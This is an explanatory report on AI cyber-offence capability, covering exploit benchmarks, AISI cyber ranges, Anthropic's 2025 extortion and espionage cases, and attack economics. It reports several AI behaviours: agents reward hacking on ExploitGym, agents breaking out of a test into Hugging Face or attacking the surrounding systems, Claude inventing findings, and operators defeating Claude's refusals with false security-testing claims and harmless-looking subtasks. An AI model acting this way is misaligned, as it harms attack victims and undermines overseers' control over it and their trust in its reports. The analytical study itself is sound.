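The general trend is less doubtful. In the calculation made before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and METR's separate measurements on software tasks imply 4.2 months. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

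### ExploitGym

Earlier benchmarks that included exploit writing had at most 200 tasks each, many of them artificial. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from flaws in real software. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 involve the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 involve the Linux kernel. University researchers designed the test, and staff at AI companies gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments.

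For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the fix. It must then run code on the target with privileges the agent should not have. To check this, the target creates a new flag for each run and stores it where only code with those privileges can reach it.

An attempt succeeds only if the AI agent captures the flag by using the flaw it was given. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt to check this. On 58 attempts that human experts had also judged, one of these AI judges agreed with the experts every time and another agreed on 56.

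The second condition made a large difference. With two hours per task and the software's standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but succeeded on only 157 tasks, or 17% of the total. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and succeeded on 120. When an agent captured a flag without succeeding at the task, it had usually come across an easier flaw nearby. Occasionally an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the software for a new one. This is reward hacking, like a cleaning robot covering up a mess instead of cleaning it, although exploiting a different flaw also takes real skill.

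Wang and colleagues then switched on the standard defences and repeated the tasks that the agents had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. More time would probably have raised the scores, since Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

Some tasks may be impossible, because a flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker do anything more. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, and exploits are so difficult to write that they could not easily have obtained a full set. The lack of complete published solutions also makes it less likely that a model memorised the answers. Across all their runs, including some of six hours, the agents solved 239 tasks. The results do not show whether each of the remaining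 659 was too hard for those agents or impossible for anyone.

Later scores suggest that many of the tasks were hard but solvable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a success rate of 42.4% for that model, which would be about 381 tasks on the full set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol each scored about 30%.

An agent that cannot solve its task may look for the flag elsewhere. In July 2026, agents taking this test left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks to check whether a model would attack the systems around the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

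A model can also score highly on old flaws because it remembers them from training. ExploitBench is another test of the second kind. The UK and US institutes used it on the open model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder, but 39% is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with a flaw it has never seen. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

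### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from scouting to control of the whole network. AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

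Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones. A newer version of the model then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

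Both ranges were weakly defended, and their builders had planted a route through them. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Its defences follow many recommended practices, and nobody planted a way in. The agents began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

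AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

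The agents formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. In 2025, Singer and colleagues had to supply much of the technical machinery themselves.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weaker evidence about agents' ability to break in than about what they can do once they reach the internal systems.

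### Why testers switch off safeguards

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 a second time with OpenAI's normal safety filters on. The filters stopped the model before its first action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. A test with the filters on would have measured the filters and shown almost nothing about the model's ability.

Testers measure how well models can hack without safeguards because safeguards can fail. When OpenAI used known types of jailbreak to request forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, although further filters might have caught the rest. Developers also run models internally with fewer restrictions, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can try to remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind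 the best closed ones at hacking, and later measured a smaller gap. Tests of closed models without safeguards therefore give a rough forecast of the hacking ability that will soon be widely available.

A model tested with its filters off may still score below its maximum, because it keeps the refusals it learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks. A larger budget, better surrounding software or occasional human advice might also raise the score. Switching off the filters also makes the test more dangerous. In one exercise, AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's filters and gave it live internet access, and the agent took unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network. OpenAI says this setup was meant to imitate the conditions of a human attacker.

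### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy closed some of the gaps between AISI's earlier ranges and a real company network.

| Feature | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route through the network | planted by the builders | none planted |
| Starting point | already inside | connected, but with no account |
| Security controls | weak | strong |
| Automatic protection on machines | none | yes |
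| People or AI responding to alerts | none | none |
| Real users and cloud services | none | none |
| Choice of target | made by the testers | made by the testers |

The most serious remaining gap is the lack of defenders, which means the tests provide little evidence about stealth. In The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of alarms without consequence. If each of the test's 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who would then shut the attacker out, the agent would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. These figures are invented, and a careful agent might set off fewer alarms. Agents in Zero Energy had to get past automatic protection, but nobody investigated warnings or disconnected machines during the many hours that a run took.

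Other differences make the result hard to apply to a particular company. Zero Energy is small and has all its machines on site, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. AISI turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A real network might be better protected in these respects, but it would also have old machines, forgotten accounts and employees who make mistakes.

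Tests on real products avoid some of these problems. The security company Irregular has agents attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over the previous model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none in the top category. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, using flaws it had discovered. In another exercise on a real system, a model run by AISI found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

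Testing against a fixed target can make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because a criminal who wants money can try many companies until one turns out to be weak. At $168 a run, 100 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. In the tests, the agent also has permission to attack, and the run ends when it reaches the goal. The tests do not show whether the agent could profit from stolen data, what damage it might do by accident, or how often it would attack without being told to.

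Attackers may not need the skills that the hardest tests measure. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency blamed publicly available hacking software combined with cheap open models, and said that AI was making attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive. For organisations that neglect basic security, April's weakly defended range may be the more realistic test.

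## The first reported AI-run espionage campaign, 2025

Criminals and spies had started using AI agents on real networks while testers were trying them out on simulated ones. Anthropic reported two important cases in 2025. One was an extortion scheme in which a person directed the agent throughout. The other was an espionage campaign in which the agent worked for hours at a time, with operators spending only minutes checking in on it.

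### Extortion with a person in charge

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher.

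Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped during break-ins, and disguised malicious software to evade security programs. It then sorted the stolen files, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting an organisation with selling its data or blackmailing people whose details were in it.

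The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code reads as it works. The file listed the criminal's preferred methods and which victims to prioritise, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

Anthropic has given two accounts of how people and Claude divided the work in this case. In August, it wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, comparing the case with a more autonomous one, Anthropic wrote that people had been very much in the loop and directing the work.

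The details fit the November description better. In the sample session summaries that Anthropic wrote to illustrate the case, the criminal makes specific requests, such as repairing a tool or finding a victim's financial systems, and has switched off Claude Code's requests for confirmation. So the criminal kept telling the agent what to do next, but did not approve every command.

### The campaign against about 30 organisations

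In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation by a group it labelled GTG-1002. The group had tried to get into roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. It spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. The main source is Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), released on 13 November with a blog post of the same title.

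Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities in models, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the evidence included the hidden network through which the operators reached Claude and the overlap between their targets and China's known targets (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The operators also worked Chinese office hours, stopped for lunch and took Chinese public holidays off. Outsiders cannot properly check the attribution, because working hours are easy to fake and Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry told The New York Times that China does not support hacking (*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*).

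The operators had built software that divided each attack into small tasks, gave the tasks to separate copies of Claude, collected the results and moved on to the next stage. The hacking tools were mostly open-source programs that professional security testers also use. The group's custom software mainly connected these tools to Claude.

Claude's training should have made it refuse such work. The operators got around this by telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The small tasks also helped to deceive it, because each looked harmless on its own. Small tasks were probably easier for the model too, since AISI's time horizons suggest that a Claude model of that period would have been much less reliable on a whole intrusion than on its parts.

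### Six phases

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. In the first, people did nearly everything. They chose a target, entered it into the framework and persuaded Claude to take part.

Claude then searched the target's systems for services it could reach and possible weaknesses. It did this for several organisations at once and kept each one's findings separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. People gave it little guidance during this phase, but a person reviewed the results before the attack went further.

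In the third phase, Claude examined the weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested that code. It then reported its findings to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and other credentials to spread further inside the target's network. It tried them on different systems and worked out what each one opened. People reviewed the credentials, authorised their use and decided whether Claude could enter especially sensitive systems.

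Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, when it searched databases, extracted information and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. People made the final decision about what to take and keep.

The sixth phase was documentation, although Claude produced it throughout the campaign. Its records of systems, credentials and stolen data allowed an operator to resume an attack after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group gave other teams its continuing access to some victims.

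The approvals came later than this outline suggests. In Anthropic's example of the third phase, a person approves the break-in only after Claude has confirmed from the responses it receives that its attack code works. In the example of the fifth phase, Claude logs in with stolen credentials, copies account details, creates a hidden account for later use and downloads the results before anyone approves the final selection. If the examples list the steps in order, an operator who refused at that point could have limited the theft, but Claude would already have broken into the database and copied from it.

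### What "80 to 90 percent" could mean

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80–90% of it. Anthropic never defined what the percentage measures, and its descriptions vary. In the full report, it applied the figure to tactical work and estimated the human share at 10–20% of "total effort". In the blog post, it applied the figure to the whole campaign. In written testimony, Graham applied it to tasks and counted directing Claude and reviewing its output as the remaining 10–20%.

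The report does give times for its two worked examples, from which one can calculate

*human share = human time ÷ (human time + agent time)*

The human share is smallest when the human time is shortest and the agent time is longest, and largest in the opposite case.

| Example | Human time | Agent time | Smallest human share | Largest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 2–10 minutes | 1–4 hours | 2 ÷ 242 = 0.8% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14.3% |
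| Extracting a database | 5–20 minutes | 2–6 hours | 5 ÷ 365 = 1.4% | 20 ÷ 140 = 14.3% |

The human share is therefore roughly 1% to 14%. The extremes are unlikely, since a job that takes the agent longer probably also gives people more to review. If the shortest human time is paired with the shortest agent time, and the longest with the longest, the share is between 3% and 5%. By this measure, the agent did about 95% of the work in the examples, which is more than Anthropic claimed for the whole campaign.

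Counting steps gives a lower figure. In the first example, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by people, who review the findings and approve the break-in, so the agent's share is 88%. In the database example, the count is nine to two, or 82%. Both results fall within Anthropic's range, which may be a coincidence. The counts also depend on how finely one divides the work. Anthropic groups the 14 actions into five tasks, and comparing those tasks with the two human actions would put the agent's share at 71%.

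A third method measures how much human labour the agent replaced. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager, which would be ten-elevenths of the labour, or 91%. An hour of agent time can replace much more than an hour of a person's time, so this measure may differ from the first.

None of these shares measures control. An operator who spends two minutes deciding whether to break into a government agency does very little of the work, but can prevent all the later steps by deciding against it. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six such decision points. People made the decision at every one it describes, so Claude gave none of those main approvals. Between those points, Claude made many smaller decisions, such as which internal system to examine next.

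The examples also leave out the building of the framework. Klein called this the hardest part of the whole system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, and said that people had done it. If the building took *B* hours and served *n* targets, and each target then needed *h* hours from people and *a* hours from the agent, then

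*human share = (B/n + h) ÷ (B/n + h + a)*

Nobody outside the group knows *B*. Suppose building the framework took people 400 hours, and each target then took half an hour of human attention and ten hours of agent work. Leaving out the building time, people did about 5% of the work. With 30 targets, including it adds more than 13 human hours per target and raises the human share to 58%. With 300 targets, the share would be about 15%. A low human share is therefore more plausible for an attack that uses an existing framework than for the first campaign to use it. Whether a framework already exists also affects how many skilled people later attackers need.

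Anthropic estimated the shares from the speed, volume and pattern of activity on its own service, which would have shown little of any time the operators spent reading stolen files or repairing the framework. Its figure is probably fair for the activity it could see, but that was the part of the operation where the AI's share was highest.

Speed was one of Anthropic's main reasons for believing that the agent had worked autonomously. In its blog post, Anthropic first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is faster than a person could type, so it is good evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence of independent judgement, because the framework's fixed instructions could also have triggered many of the requests.

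### Invented findings

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Graham said had limited the operation's effectiveness. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The company did not publish an error rate, so it is hard to tell how large the obstacle was. In the two examples, the human operators also seem to have spent too little time to check the work carefully. Ten minutes is enough to read a summary and try a password, but hardly enough to verify several hours of work. Either the operators did much of their checking at other times, or they accepted much of the work without checking it.

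Some of these mistakes are easier to catch than others. A program can test a password by trying to log in, but judging whether a stolen document is secret takes knowledge of the subject. An attacker could automate the easy checks and leave the rest to people. The obstacle also shrinks as models improve. The agents that solved Zero Energy in 2026 had nobody checking their intermediate results.

The human reviews in the 2025 campaign caught errors and let the operators decide how far to go. More reliable models make such reviews less necessary for catching errors, but a spy agency may still want a person to decide whether to enter a foreign ministry's network.

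### The critics and the replies

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported a common complaint in the industry that AI's actual role in the attacks was unclear.

One reason was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses or malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products could detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

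Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. The answer is reasonable for those partners, but private sharing did not help organisations without an agreement and left the public unable to test Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. The full report contains only partial answers to these questions.

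Anthropic seems to have changed its practice since then. Its September 2026 threat report included indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, though it still gave no overall figures for misuse (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

The argument over autonomy was partly about wording. In its blog post, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein was more cautious, telling CyberScoop that the group still needed a human operator, which was why the company had not called the attack fully automatic. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which later questioned Graham, used "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the title of its announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

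Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, made a more substantial objection in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She called the campaign a hybrid, doubted the 90% figure and thought attackers could be similarly efficient with existing frameworks and scripts. She is probably right about scanning, since scanners have run unsupervised for decades. It is harder to see how a fixed script could write attack code for a newly found weakness or pick out the stolen records a spy would want. Anthropic says Claude did both, but it published no logs or code that would let others verify this.

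Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed with the critics that the attacks were trivial, but he was alarmed that the AI had largely run the sequence by itself. Later data from Anthropic support this distinction. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue. The median was 16, but several actors Anthropic rated low-risk had used more than 30. Guru and colleagues nevertheless gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because it had linked ordinary techniques into a continuous operation. The score is Anthropic's own and partly measures how much the AI contributed, so it does not independently confirm the original account.

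Some critics suspected the company's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic did stand to gain, since it sells AI to defenders and the report urges security teams to try AI for defence. Graham also used the case in Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But the company also admitted that attackers had fooled its flagship product, and that it had taken up to two weeks from the first confirmed offensive activity to detect them. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want outside evidence, but they do not show that its account is false.

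Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose an American service that was likely to catch them when they could have used a private model. She suggested that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the best available. His explanation is simpler, and the group's effort to hide its traffic suggests that it did not want to be caught.

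Outside confirmation of Anthropic's account is limited. The American research organisation MITRE added the campaign to its public catalogue of attacks and attributed it to an actor with a "likely China nexus", but the entry closely follows Anthropic's description. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets, and adds that its impact is unknown. Nothing in the account is technically implausible, particularly given the hacking tests of 2026, but Anthropic is the only source for exactly how the work was divided between Claude and its operators.

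### Which roles had moved to the agent

Labour had shifted from the human operators to Claude more than any other part of the attack. Even if Anthropic's percentage is too high, Claude did most of the scouting, testing, searching and record-keeping, and the operators would have needed many more people without it.

The skill came from Claude, which wrote attack code and interpreted what it found, from open-source tools that contained years of other people's expertise, and from the group's programmers, who knew how to combine the two in a framework. An operator who later entered a target and read the summaries may not have needed to be skilled. Singer and colleagues had likewise built human skill into Incalmo.

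The human operators decided to spy and picked the organisations, while Claude chose only among the systems it found once inside. This makes the campaign an ordered attack, even though the agent had been deceived about its purpose. The operators also gave the main approvals, although some came after Claude had already tested an exploit or copied data. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the language model as "the attacker, supervised". That fairly describes who did the work, but it understates the role of the operators, who also chose the victims and built the system.

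In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that people and AI working together was still the norm in cyber operations, in both research and practice. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to criminals, activists and other states' spies, and that publicly available software now reproduced much of its framework. In those cases, too, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

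## What changes when attackers need fewer skilled people

GTG-1002 needed skilled programmers to build its framework but much less skill to run it. Before agents, a serious intrusion usually took skilled people from start to finish. Such people are scarce, and many can earn good money legally. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that this shortage limited the number of attacks, so software that replaces skilled people could lead to far more attacks.

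The argument combines three claims that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018: more people can attack, each attacker can run more attacks, and targets that once weren't worth the effort now are. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an experienced gang might attack ten times as often while beginners still fail.

### Newcomers and small targets

The evidence that AI creates new attackers is mixed. In April 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* judged AI too unreliable to work fully autonomously or to help low-skilled people much. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that by October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike was warning that such people would probably become much more dangerous within a year. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that most small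 criminals will not become advanced hackers but will be able to rent services that provide a better hacker's skills. One capable builder could then supply thousands of customers.

The claim about small targets has a clearer economic basis. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe a criminal's gain from a new flaw as

*value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack*

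Suppose each victim is worth $1 to an attacker on average. A flaw in a program with 10 million users brings in $10 million, so it is worth finding even if that costs $1 million. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users brings in only $10,000. It may be much easier to find, but if a person's time still costs $50,000, the attacker loses $40,000. If an agent can find it for $500, the attacker makes $9,500. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why programs with few users have been fairly safe despite weak security.

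The same reasoning applies after a break-in. Ransomware usually locks every file and demands payment, because it takes too long to study each victim and work out what they would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do that work, using half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. A model also discovered, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The scan cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, so in 2025 the better results were not always worth the extra money.

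Defences also affect which targets are worthwhile. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack pays only if

*benefit × (1 − chance of being blocked) > cost of the attempt*

If an attempt costs $5,000 and a success brings in $100,000, a defender who blocks more than 95% of attempts makes the attack unprofitable. At $168, the price of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the defender would have to block more than 99.8%.

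### What agents cost compared with paid testers

The most direct comparison comes from penetration testing, in which companies pay security professionals to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, uses one model to direct a changing group of up to eight others, and checks findings before submitting them. Each weakness earned points for its severity and for the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

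| Participant | Score | Valid reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| Median professional | 59.0 | varied | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |

Lin and colleagues' summary says that ARTEMIS came second overall and that some versions cost $18 an hour, but these are different versions. The one that came second cost about as much as an average American tester's salary. The $18 version beat five of the ten professionals, and nearly half its reports were wrong. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that outside companies charge $100 to $300 an hour, which is more than a salary. The paper's own agent took over accounts in a test network for an average of $17.47 each.

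The agents and the professionals had different strengths. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it could not work well with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page. The experiment was easier than a real attack for both groups, because the university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched each agent the whole time, so the hourly prices leave out some human labour.

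Agents have since become cheap to run against simpler targets. The system in *Mako* (2026) worked through 104 test websites for $479, or about $4.61 for each one it solved. At that price, model fees hardly matter to a criminal, and the main expense is the work people still have to do.

### The limit set by the remaining human work

Suppose an attack used to take one person 100 hours and agents now do all but 10 of them. In 100 hours, that person can now run ten attacks. In general, if a fraction *h* of the original work still needs a person, then

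*maximum increase in one person's output = 1 ÷ h*

The limit is 5 times at 20%, 10 times at 10% and 100 times at 1%. Amdahl's law describes the same relationship in computing, where the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Faster or more numerous agents can bring an attacker closer to the limit, but only reducing *h* raises it.

Automation adds the most attacks per person when little human work is left. Cutting the human share of the work from 20% to 10% lets one person run five more attacks in the same time, but cutting it from 2% to 1% allows fifty more. A small cut in the little human work that remains could therefore matter more than all the earlier automation.

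Anthropic estimated that people supplied 10–20% of the effort in the 2025 espionage campaign, which would imply a limit of five to ten. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate compares the people's effort with Claude's, not with the effort people would have needed without it. Agents also create new work for people, such as checking for invented findings. If this takes the person in the example five extra hours, the human time rises to 15 hours and the limit falls from 10 to 6.7.

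The step that still needs a person limits how fast the whole operation can run. If agents can break into 50 companies a week but a gang's only negotiator can handle five ransom demands in that time, the gang collects at most five ransoms a week. Doubling the speed of the break-ins would only add victims the gang has no time to extort.

Choosing targets probably won't slow criminals who want money, because one instruction to attack every company with a certain weakness can cover thousands. A spy agency has to be more selective, but it has fewer targets. Checking results takes longer, since someone may still have to judge whether a stolen file is valuable. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers as becoming "AI agent babysitters", which suggests supervision still takes up much of their time.

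Collecting the money may be harder to automate than the hacking. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined nearly 98,000 AI-related discussions on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read several thousand of them closely. They argue that a lack of technical skill had seldom held these criminals back, because they could already buy or copy ready-made tools, and that the harder part was the "boring" work of administration, handling customers and turning the proceeds into usable money while police and payment companies tried to stop them. They found almost no discussion of agents doing this work.

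Criminals also have to keep their access to models and servers. From 2024 on, forum users complained that it was hard to find a jailbreak that worked for more than a week, and in 2026 more swindlers were selling fake access to Claude to other criminals. Some thieves use other people's accounts instead. Knutsson (2026) reports in *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears* that a start-up founder found $449 in charges from OpenAI and Anthropic after someone misused stolen access keys. Attackers who run an open model on their own computer avoid this problem, but they have to pay for the hardware and usually settle for a weaker model.

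### Risk models that follow the stages of an attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much AI changes each part of the risk. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states, using the four quantities of the simple misuse model: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They also split the chance of success by attack stage, so that they could estimate AI's help with breaking in, for example, separately from its help with spreading inside the network.

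The researchers first estimated each quantity without AI, using incident data and expert review. They then asked how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They combined the answers by repeatedly drawing values from the ranges the experts gave.

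With the best models of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by top states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, apparently because the simulated experts thought an unreliable AI would hinder very capable attackers. No single quantity explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

The results give little support to the claim that each attacker will run many more attacks. Attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. However, in the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of numbers and amounts, such as attempts per attacker, were up to 70% below those of the human experts. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large.

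The ransomware models fit the claim about small targets better. In them, AI increased the number of attackers going after small companies but hardly changed the number going after large ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the agents of 2026 are far more capable than the ones they considered. Their method is still useful because it lets people who disagree about the total identify which quantity they disagree about.

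### Accomplices as a check on crime

A skilled accomplice is also a risk to the person who hires one. Accomplices can refuse to take part, inform the police, quarrel over money, or get arrested and testify. If each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the group within a year, then

*chance of exposure = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of accomplices. With ten accomplices the chance is 40%, and with two it is about 10%. The 5% is invented, but ten is the size of the team that Graham thought Claude had replaced in the espionage campaign. Accomplices may also limit how far a crime goes, since someone willing to steal from a bank may refuse to shut down a hospital.

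An agent can replace an accomplice only if it does what the criminal asks. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as reporting die rolls, and let them delegate the reporting to a machine. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, a preprint of the study, reports that people sought to cheat more often when they could set a general goal or choose training examples instead of giving the machine explicit instructions. Setting a goal such as maximising profit lets a person seek a dishonest result without asking the machine to lie.

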